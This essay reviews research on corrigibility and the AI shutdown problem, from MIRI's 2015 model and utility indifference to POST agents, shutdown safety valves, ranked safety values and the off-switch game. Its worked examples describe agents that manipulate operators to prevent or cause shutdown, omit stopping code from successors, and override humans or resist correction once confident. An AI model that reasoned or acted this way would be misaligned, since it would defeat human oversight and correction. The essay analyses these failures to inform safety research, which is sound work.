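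Hibbard and Schmidhuber failed to write down the goals they intended. A machine that learns to detect brightness instead of tanks lacks knowledge of what its makers meant. The diamond machine knows more about diamond after its discovery than before, but its goal no longer connects with what it knows. The machine that manipulates its operator may understand the operator perfectly and use that understanding to change the operator's mind.

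In Soares's scheme for labelled data, there is almost no difference between knowing what people value and pursuing it, because the labels directly change the ratings by which the system acts. The difference matters more when he discusses modelling the operator. He grants that a system with a refined model of people may already have the data to tell which open questions matter to them, but he thinks the hard part is getting it to act on that knowledge "in exactly the right way".

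The papers already denied that knowing people's values is enough to make a system act on them. People can understand what natural selection "intended", for example, and use contraception anyway. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a system "must also be explicitly constructed to pursue" the intended goals. The wording in MIRI's revision, "somehow be deliberately constructed", sounds less confident that anyone could spell out how to connect knowledge to motivation. The contraception example shows that an agent can know what was intended without being motivated to pursue it. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a machine that people had trained to pursue their goals, since natural selection involved no attempt to make anyone care about its "intentions". But it does mean that a language model's good answers to moral questions are, on their own, evidence of knowledge rather than motivation.

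The three tasks also differ in how hard the papers took them to be. The papers' strongest language, "difficult if not impossible" and "implausible if not impossible", is about writing values out. The outlook for a machine knowing those values was more hopeful, because an intelligent machine was expected to become good at modelling people. The papers describe open problems in getting a machine to pursue those values, but don't estimate how hard those problems would be.

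### Why aim at something so hard?

None of the papers explains why anyone should try to specify values if the task is this difficult. The ordering makes most sense if we assume, though no passage says so, that specification is unlikely to succeed at first but that people can reach it through repeated correction. The papers treat early mistakes as inevitable, which supports the first part of this assumption. Soares's comparison with cats gives some support to the second, since training may succeed at a task where every hand-written rule fails.

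Treating corrigibility as a safeguard for value specification assumes that specification is difficult but possible. If it were easy, a safeguard against getting it wrong would matter little, and if it were impossible, the safeguard could at best let someone switch the machine off.

The calculation in which five attempts raised the chance of success from 20% to 67% took for granted that programmers catch and correct every failure. Suppose instead, again purely for illustration, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, and that people manage to correct each failure with probability *c*. An uncorrected failure ends the series, because the machine is now out of control. A further attempt takes place only if every earlier one has failed and been corrected. The chance of this is *q* = (1 − *p*) × *c* for each earlier attempt, so over *n* attempts

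chance of eventual success = *p* × (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*).

For 20 attempts this gives:

| Chance of correcting a failure (*c*) | Eventual success | Uncorrected failure | 20 corrected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | almost 0 |

A safeguard that works nine times out of ten leaves the project with little better than an even chance of success. Even an unlimited number of attempts would raise that chance only from 0.52 to 0.53, because each new attempt is another opportunity for an uncorrected failure. On these numbers, better specification and better correction help about equally. Doubling *p* to 0.2 while keeping *c* at 0.9 raises the chance of success to 0.71, and halving the rate of failed corrections instead raises it to 0.66.

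At *p* = 0.9, a single attempt without correction succeeds nine times out of ten, so correction can add at most 0.1 to the probability of success. At *p* = 0, perfect correction produces 20 shutdowns and no successes.

In the model, success is always obvious, but in practice some errors look like success. *No Easy Eutopia*, from the research organization Forethought, considers a mild form of this problem by asking whether futures that seem wonderful might still fall far short of the best ones. If so, a machine could lose most of the available value without giving anyone a reason to press the button. In the model, a corrected failure also does no harm, whereas a real machine may do irreversible harm before anyone stops it. In the railway example, the machine could cause a crash before people learn that it overvalues crashes.

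Real attempts are not independent either. If programmers overlook something because it seems too obvious to mention, they will probably overlook it next time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their whole approach cannot work, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1, but even with perfect correction the chance of success over 20 attempts falls from 0.88 to 0.49. Learning from failures improves the chance of success by raising *p* in later attempts.

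How much people learn depends on what kind of correction they make. If the programmers only forbid whatever went wrong last time, they are patching, and Soares's own explanation of why patching fails counts against the reconstruction. For *p* to rise, they must be able to replace the goal or the rules by which the machine learns it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some theoretical encouragement. In their model, a person who keeps changing the robot's goal to suit the current state of resources can benefit from the robot even under adversarial assumptions, although the goal is always incomplete. But their robot always accepts the new goal, so the result shows what correction could achieve if a machine were corrigible.

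### A simpler explanation of the ranking

The authors may have ranked value learning first only because the benefit comes from it, without assuming anything about its difficulty, just as medical researchers aim for a cure however hard the disease is to treat. Soares's closing sentence, that value learning "could enable success", describes what would follow if it worked, without giving odds. If the authors saw no other route to a good outcome, they could also have thought that people had to solve value learning whatever the odds. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) adopted the division between value specification and error tolerance, and its abstract ranks neither above the other.

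This explanation is simpler, and it accounts for the sentence that ranks them, but it explains the whole programme less well. The agenda describes programmers who go on improving a flawed system, which is a sensible plan only if the improvements make progress toward fixing it. MIRI's researchers need not have thought success likely, but they must have thought it possible and expected correction to help. The reconstruction is best read as a condition for their plan to be reasonable, since the evidence that they believed it is only indirect.

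The difficulty of specifying values isn't enough to justify Soares's order, because others have reversed it in response to the same difficulty. Nayebi (2026), in a workshop paper, presents corrigibility as a more neutral safety target "rather than specifying all of human value". To prefer Soares's order, one also has to believe that correcting repeated failures is likely to lead to success before a failure occurs that nobody can correct.

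## The shutdown problem, in 2015 and since

Repeated correction can lead to success only if the machine keeps accepting it. Soares and colleagues looked for such a machine in the simplest case, an expected utility maximizer with a button that tells it to shut down. They studied shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that raises the main difficulties in a simple setting, and they could define it exactly. They did not expect anyone to fit a real machine with this kind of button.

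### The model

The model has three steps. The agent takes an action, *a*₁. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent learns which from an observation, *o*. The agent then takes a second action, *a*₂, which may be to shut down. It chooses both actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂), and when it chooses *a*₁ it takes into account how it will respond to each observation.

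The programmers have two functions from which to build U. U_N is their untrusted first attempt at their own goals, and U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues want a combination that meets five conditions, which they call desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
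4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

These conditions cover less than the paper's informal definition of corrigibility. They don't require the agent to repair a broken shutdown button, and they address deception only where it affects whether the button is pressed.

The fifth condition formalizes corrigibility's role as a safeguard. An agent that shut itself down at the first opportunity, whatever anyone did, would satisfy the other four conditions but be useless. All of the agent's useful behavior comes from U_N, and the rest of the design only has to stop the agent when someone objects. The model also ends with *a*₂, so it leaves out the further attempts that correction makes possible.

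### The reward for shutting down

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If U_S gives a fixed reward for shutting down after a press and less for doing anything else, the agent will shut down when told to, but the size of the reward also affects what it does before the press.

For example, suppose the agent's default action has a utility of 10 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can also manipulate the programmers to lower the chance of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but the effort reduces its utility under U_N to 9. If the reward for shutdown is 0, the default action has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while preventing the press has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

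| Reward for shutdown | Default action | Preventing the press | Causing the press | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | cause |

A reward that is too high may be as dangerous as one that is too low. If the agent cannot reach the button, it may do harm on purpose so that the programmers will press it.

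Soares and colleagues prove that this happens in general. However much utility the agent loses by taking a manipulative action of this kind, a low enough reward makes preventing the press worthwhile (Theorem 1), and a high enough reward makes causing it worthwhile (Theorem 2). In the example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. But if manipulation reduces utility by only 0.01 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to roughly 9.98 to 10.00, so the programmers would have almost no room for error with an agent that is good at manipulating people.

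The right reward for shutdown also changes as the agent works. Suppose the programmers set it at 10 and the agent then wins a lottery, so that if the button is not pressed, its default action is worth 20 and manipulation to prevent the press is worth 19. The default now scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and manipulation scores 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 10 = 18.1, so the agent resists shutdown again.

### Utility indifference

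Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, replaces the fixed reward with compensation that depends on the agent's own expectations. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse,

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + *f*(*a*₁), if somebody does.

They choose the correction *f* so that, for every first action, the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one:

E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] = E[U_S + *f*(*a*₁) | press; *a*₁].

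Since *f*(*a*₁) is a fixed number once the agent has acted, it can be moved out of the expectation, which gives

*f*(*a*₁) = E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[U_S | press; *a*₁].

The first term adds what the agent would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. In the case above in which shutdown is worth 20, *f* for the default action is 10 − 20 = −10, so a press is worth 20 − 10 = 10, the same as no press. For either kind of manipulation, *f* is 9 − 20 = −11, and the agent gets 9 with or without a press. The agent therefore prefers the default action, however likely a press is.

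Soares and colleagues prove three encouraging results about this agent. After a press, it chooses its final action as a U_S maximizer would, because adding the same number to every option doesn't change which is best (Theorem 3). Before a press, it ranks its actions only by how much U_N it expects if nobody presses the button, so it will not give up any of that expected U_N to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). It therefore acts like a U_N maximizer that believes the button will stay unpressed, and if the button does stay unpressed, the agent continues to maximize U_N (Theorem 5).

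### Successors that nobody can stop

The same property leads to the first failure. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can include code that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, but adding it takes a little extra time. Suppose U_N is 10 for the project without the code and 9.99 with it. If someone presses the button, U_S is −1,000 when the machines keep running and 1 when they stop.

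Without the stopping code, *f* is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which raises the −1,000 to 10. With the code, *f* is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, which raises the 1 to 9.99. The agent leaves the code out because 10 is more than 9.99. In general (Theorem 6), the agent will take any gain in U_N, however small, and however much this damages its ability to shut down, because the correction fully offsets the damage. The indifference agent therefore fails the condition about successors completely, and it would treat its own shutdown code the same way when rewriting itself.

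Soares and colleagues see a tension between wanting an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour and wanting it to maximize U_N otherwise, since remaining stoppable takes effort that a pure U_N maximizer would spend elsewhere. They also reject an agent that preserves the behaviour above all else, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Managing the news

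In the other failure, U_N gives the agent 10 utils (units of utility) if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 utils. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected U_N *given no press* is 10. The correction makes a press worth the same, so the agent values building the arm at 10 utils and builds it.

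The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent acts as if committing to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news". This reasoning leads the agent to cause button presses after bad luck. It would also lead the agent to remove a device that pressed the button after good luck, so the agent has an incentive to prevent some presses too.

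Larger stakes make the behaviour more worrying. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 500 utils or a gamble with a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 99% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 10 on average, but if the agent arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, it values the gamble at 1,000. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after each loss, so that people will press the button. If the agent expects people to shut it down when it receives what U_N counts as very good news, it has an incentive to change the people.

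Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be fixable if the agent reasoned about the effects of its actions instead of what a press of the shutdown button would be evidence for. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with successor agents, because compensating the agent for lost utility is central to the technique.

### What a working button would leave uncovered

Even a design that met all five conditions would only partly protect people. Until someone presses the button, the agent treats U_N as if it were entirely right and may do irreversible harm.

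People also have to notice that something is wrong. The conditions remove the agent's incentive to mislead people about whether to press the button, but U_N may give it other incentives to mislead them. For instance, if U_N rewards customer satisfaction, it may also reward making bad results look good.

Finally, someone has to write U_S, the utility function meant to make the agent shut down. "Corrigibility" assumes that the programmers already have it, and calls this assumption unrealistic. A program that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world could save itself to disk and turn off the power. But an agent that has started to put up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once. If it first has to take down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. If it must dispose of dangerous materials, it may find a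 way that satisfies U_S as written but defeats its purpose.

This last problem is value specification on a smaller scale. "Stop safely" leaves as much shared human knowledge unstated as "cure cancer" does, although a mistake may matter less if the agent does become inactive soon afterwards. The safeguard is easier to specify than the goal only if safe shutdown depends on a small enough part of what people value.

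### Other ways to balance the two functions

Armstrong first proposed indifference in 2010. He recalls in his 2015 workshop paper that people had suggested giving a machine the false belief that nobody would ever press its off button. He preferred to change the machine's values. In his design, the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The programmers adjust the utility function so that the machine values the two outcomes equally and therefore has no reason to interfere with the signal. They can do this without understanding the function in detail.

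That design gives the machine no incentive to prevent or cause shutdown by this route, but it doesn't make the machine preserve the button. Armstrong says it might dismantle the button for raw materials. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with finding the flaw that Theorem 6 describes. The entry adds that the alternative, an agent that does not take future corrections into account, will disapprove of later versions of itself that use different corrections.

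Another idea is to give the two functions fixed weights, say 75% for U_N given no press and 25% for U_S given a press, whatever the real chance of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing its button if and only if the asteroid hits. Because its calculation holds the chance of a press at 25%, it acts as if it had reduced the chance of an impact to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to repair this by requiring the assumed chance of a press to match the real one once the agent has chosen. In the asteroid case there may be no such choice, because adopting each plan changes the chance of a press that made the plan look best. They then proposed treating the press as something set from outside the agent's causal model. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent would misjudge the world because it could no longer account for real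 correlations with the button.

Armstrong's 2015 version goes beyond shutdown and lets people replace one goal, *u*, with another, *v*. When they do so, the agent's utility becomes

*v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the change fails),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Take the chess robot from the start, which expected 100 points from chess if its makers left it alone and 130 under a function that also counted checkers. If they make the change, it expects 130 − 130 + 100 = 100. Blocking them would cost it ten games and leave it with 90, so it lets them go ahead.

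This is much closer to the repeated attempts that the MIRI programme seems to need. The robot neither resists the change of goal nor seeks it, and it pursues its current goal fully until then. But it gives no weight to its later goal, so it would ruin its prospects at checkers for a tiny gain at chess. Armstrong describes this as a feature of the setup, though perhaps an undesirable one.

He also accepts the criticism that such an agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might build subagents without it, and he thinks a small change might solve this. Oddly, Soares and colleagues say that his version already avoids the failure with successors. Their only objection is that it makes agents act on what look like false beliefs.

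### Agents that learn, and a protective layer

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked the narrower question of whether an agent that learns from rewards will learn to avoid interruptions if people sometimes interrupt it. According to Arbital, the answer depends on how the agent learns.

Suppose people often stop a robot in the corridor outside their office. If the robot uses a learning method called Sarsa, it rates each situation by the rewards that actually followed, so it may learn to avoid the corridor. If it uses Q-learning, it rates each situation by the best next step available there. An interruption doesn't change which step would have been best, so the corridor keeps its value. Sarsa behaves much like Q-learning here if it is modified slightly to treat interruptions as a special case.

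This result addresses agents that would prevent the button from being pressed, and it applies to methods that people use. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent doesn't reason about itself or modify its own code, so they leave aside the condition about successors, the one that utility indifference fails most clearly.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, addresses that gap. He constructs a safety layer for utility maximizers of any ability. The layer removes the incentive to resist changes to their goals, and the resulting agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of it. The 2015 agent lacked this second incentive, although protecting one's own safety features is only part of the fourth condition. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes" and tests it in simulations. In a hostile universe, something may be strong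 enough to break the layer, and he leaves open how an agent could fail gracefully under such an attack.

### How general the difficulty is

All these designs start from a particular utility function. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what any agent would do if it could leave its shutdown button alone, prevent a press, or press it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists six assumptions behind one of Thornley's theorems, including that the agent has consistent preferences, favours higher chances of better results, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't mind manipulating the button as such.

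Given these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The rewards of 0 and 20 in the table above are two instances of this. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the control of AI agents, describes three theorems by Thornley and draws out a trade-off. Telling good options from bad ones and planning patiently make an agent useful, but both can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. A patient agent will give up more now to secure what it could do later.

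The theorem does not apply to several kinds of agent. One is exactly indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed, as Armstrong wanted. Another lacks any preference about whether it is pressed, which is the basis of Thornley's own proposal. A third cares about the act of manipulating the button, as Thorstad thinks many agents would.

Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat disgusting things but, when asked to drop them, prefers to drop them. Similarly, a shutdown request gives an AI agent evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, and it means that resisting would go against what people want. Thorstad argues that Thornley's result supports worries about catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent would ignore both considerations.

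This objection counts against the claim that agents in general will resist shutdown, but it is less useful to someone who distrusts U_N, because it assumes an agent that already cares to some degree about people's wishes or about avoiding catastrophe. Thorstad stresses that this is far less than a perfect goal. His dog, he says, does not always do what he wants, but it won't eat him. But Soares and colleagues wanted the button for cases in which U_N is wrong in ways nobody has foreseen, and a missing concern for people could be one of them.

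Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár reached a pessimistic conclusion by another route in 2023. In Thorstad's account, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations the agent met during training. Some of these functions may make the agent shut down in a new situation. Swapping such a function's reward for being shut down with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function, under which a sufficiently patient agent will not shut down. Each function that leads to shutdown therefore has at least one equally likely counterpart that does not, and more if there are more such states.

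Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Training seems to constrain behaviour in new situations far more than the theorem allows, so the theorem is weak evidence about the agents people train.

### Having no preference about shutdown

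Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have a kind of incomplete preferences called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole course of events up to the agent's shutdown. A POST agent prefers a good short trajectory to a bad short one and a good long trajectory to a bad long one, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

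Having no preference differs from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two runs of different lengths will prefer the longer one if it gains an extra coin there, whereas a POST agent will still have no preference. No ordinary utility function can represent this, because it gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked. Soares and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization, though they could not say what would replace it.

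Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies neutrality, which means that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. In the earlier example, if shutdown comes late, the default action gives 10 and manipulation gives 9. If shutdown comes early, manipulation is no better than the default. A neutral agent therefore takes the default action, regardless of how manipulation would change the chance that the button is pressed.

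Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training such agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. Their method reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a run length it has already chosen, so it learns to vary the length. They measured neutrality on a scale where 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time. In the updated results, agents trained this way scored about 0.75 and 0.77 in new grids, depending on the learning algorithm, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The neutral agents also collected more of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the conventionally trained agents. The same method made four language models less willing to give something up to influence when they were shut down.

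The usefulness measure compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the run length it chose. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 100. A perfectly neutral agent takes the short run half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet gets the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that expected coins would better match the everyday sense of usefulness, but an agent that scored well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs, and would then be liable to resist shutdown.

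Neutrality thus meets the conditions against preventing and causing the press but gives up the condition that the agent otherwise maximize U_N. The size of the loss depends on the job. An agent that cannot affect the length of its run loses nothing, while one whose users would want it to keep itself running may lose a great deal. Neutrality also does not ensure that the agent's successors are neutral. Supporters of the proposal reply that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide non-neutral successors, so people could notice them and step in.

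### Wanting to shut down

Some researchers drop the requirement that the agent must not seek its own shutdown. Martin and colleagues described such an agent in 2016, and the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson later developed the idea. Conitzer builds on both in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). He would make shutdown an AI system's primary goal and its task a secondary one, and make shutdown hard to reach.

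His design puts a shutdown button between two barriers. The inner barrier is just strong enough that a system able to break through it would worry its makers, and the outer barrier is as strong as possible. A weak system cannot reach the button, so it does its task as the next best thing. A system that has become dangerously capable breaks through the inner barrier and switches itself off. For instance, if the makers fear unsupervised internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the system down at the first visit, and tell the system about it.

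No one has to notice a problem or decide to press anything, which removes one of the main limits of the 2015 button. But shutdown depends on what the system can do, not on whether its goal is mistaken, so a harmful system that never gets past the inner barrier keeps running. The makers must also think of every dangerous ability and make sure each one gives the system a way to reach the button. If they miss one, they may have built the agent that Soares and colleagues warned about, which does harm so that somebody will shut it down.

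Conitzer raises many such objections himself. The system might delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to ensure success, or create other systems to check that it has stayed off. Under some theories of rational choice, it might help similar systems shut down, because this would be evidence that they would help it. People might strengthen the inner barrier after each shutdown and try again, until the failsafe no longer served its purpose.

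Thorstad leaves the ban on causing shutdown out of his own definition of the problem for a related reason. If an agent's actions are about to lead to a catastrophe, he sees nothing obviously wrong with the agent encouraging people to turn it off.

### Ranking obedience above the task

The remaining approach keeps U_N but gives it the lowest priority. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that an agent maximizing a single reward cannot meet all five conditions in every environment, if environments may include an off action, a way for the agent to tamper with its reward, and catastrophes that earn reward. He therefore gives the agent five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

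The weights on these functions are far enough apart that no gain on the lower-ranked ones can outweigh disobedience. For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10, the weights could be 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 on the first function and acting without it scores −1, which makes a weighted difference of 2 × 43 = 86. The most the agent could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task together is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it scores higher by waiting.

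These numbers work because the task has a maximum value. Without one, no finite weight would be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) mentions a remedy in its title. A non-Archimedean utility allows one consideration to outweigh another by an infinite amount.

Nayebi's agent also proposes each action and waits for a person to allow it, whereas the 2015 agent maximizes U_N until someone presses the button. Waiting for approval reduces the danger of harm before correction, but it requires people to judge every step. Nayebi satisfies the condition about successors by stipulating that any agent the first one creates inherits the same five functions. Soares and colleagues had wanted the agent to have its own incentive to build successors that way.

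The guarantees allow for some error in learning the five functions. In a single round, the chance of failure grows at most in proportion to the error. Over many rounds, Nayebi's bound multiplies the error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds and a discount factor of 0.99 (each round counts 1% less than the one before), this factor is about 2.3 million. The true risk may be far lower than the bound, but the theorem offers little assurance about long tasks. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, although people can check a limited number of steps.

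Ranking obedience first doesn't make shutdown itself safe. *The Law of Stop* makes this point about a similar ranking by Benavoli, which works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt had stated such requirements as explicit conditions in 2023, under the name "shutdown instructability". In Nayebi's restatement, the agent must shut down when told to, a human must give the order whenever the available evidence makes continuing look worse than stopping, and immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that Carey and Everitt's definition also excludes an agent that shuts down only after resisting for a while or improperly influencing the decision.

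Carey and Everitt prove that when all three conditions hold, people are on average no worse off for having used the agent. Nayebi relies on this result to show that his agent is beneficial, so he must also assume an attentive human and a harmless shutdown. He proves that without those assumptions, a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and an agent can do more good than harm without being corrigible.

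## The case for deriving correction from uncertainty about values

Utility indifference and most of its successors take an agent that already has a goal and add a willingness to stop. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that an agent with the right kind of goal would already be willing to stop. A machine whose goal is to do what people want, but which isn't sure what that is, has a reason to let them stop it, because if they reach for the switch, it was probably about to do something they would dislike. If this argument works, developers need no separate safeguard.

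The Berkeley group's framework is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reasons that people can't necessarily put their values into words, so a machine that has to pursue those values will be uncertain about them. He calls this uncertainty "crucial" to building provably beneficial machines of any level of intelligence.

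### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which. Then

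acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2,

switching off = 0,

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both possibilities. They compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers an agent's expected result.

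This improves on indifference, since the robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone and no reason to press it. The robot also treats being switched off by a person differently from being switched off by accident. If lightning had a 40% chance of switching the robot off regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would do better to act at once.

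People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which is worse than acting once *e* exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the robot favours the action and gives probability *p* to its being good, it gains by deferring only while *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In other words, it defers while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

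*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) derives a condition for when a robot should defer to a person, assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

A small chance that a human's answer is misleading can be enough to stop a robot from deferring to her. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), in which a robot, Rob, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better not to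 ask. Alice might mislead Rob by lying or by deceiving herself about what she wants.

Neth also separates learning from deferring. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice's answer if it can then ignore her and book anyway, but it does lose if it has to do what she says. So even a robot that always welcomes information may refuse to defer.

### Uncertainty inside a mistaken framework

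If the robot's beliefs are sound, its disobedience helps the person. MIRI's objection, which predates the off-switch game, concerns a robot with mistaken beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda raised the objection against agents that learn their values, since these agents would still resist changes to the framework in which they learn. In 2015, Soares and colleagues illustrated the objection with an agent that is uncertain about its utility function.

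In their example, the programmers tell the agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, assuming that if it does something alarming, they can simply tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to switch it off to stop it from drugging them.

The off-switch game shows why. Suppose the agent thinks that giving people opiates is worth either 6 or 10, with equal probability, so that acting is worth 8. Both values are positive, so the agent expects that a person who never erred would always allow the action. Deferring to that person would also be worth 8, and the agent would gain nothing by it. If the agent expects a 5% chance that people will stop it, deferring is worth only 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. Even if the true value is −10, the agent gives that possibility no probability,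 so it can only interpret an attempt to stop it as a mistake.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a strict gain only if the robot thinks the action might be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and they leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI supported, Carey (2017) shows that a single programming error can have the same effect. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

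The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and assigns the right probability to each value, but learning θ would not change its choice. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5, and the person never gains more than 2 from the game, so they expect to lose overall.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can order the safe action and then shutdown, which yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty robot avoids them and the losses return. A large reward for shutdown fails much as it did in the 2015 model, because the working robot then shuts down too.

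### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection in *The problem of fully updated deference* applies even if the AI starts out very uncertain. Suppose an AI has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely possibilities. It can achieve a value of 100 if it pursues the true one and 0 if it pursues the other, so guessing has an expected value of 50. People know which one is true. They are less capable than the AI, but would achieve 70 if they switched it off and carried on without it, so shutdown is better than guessing.

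But the AI may also be able to stay switched on, learn from people which possibility is true, and then pursue it. If learning lowers the payoff by 5, this option is worth 95. Once the AI has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that can predict this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

The danger is that the AI learns something other than what people really want; if it learns correctly, the result may be fine. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it is uncertain about the colour, it has a reason to ask them. After they answer "red", it has no reason to keep them alive or let them switch it off.

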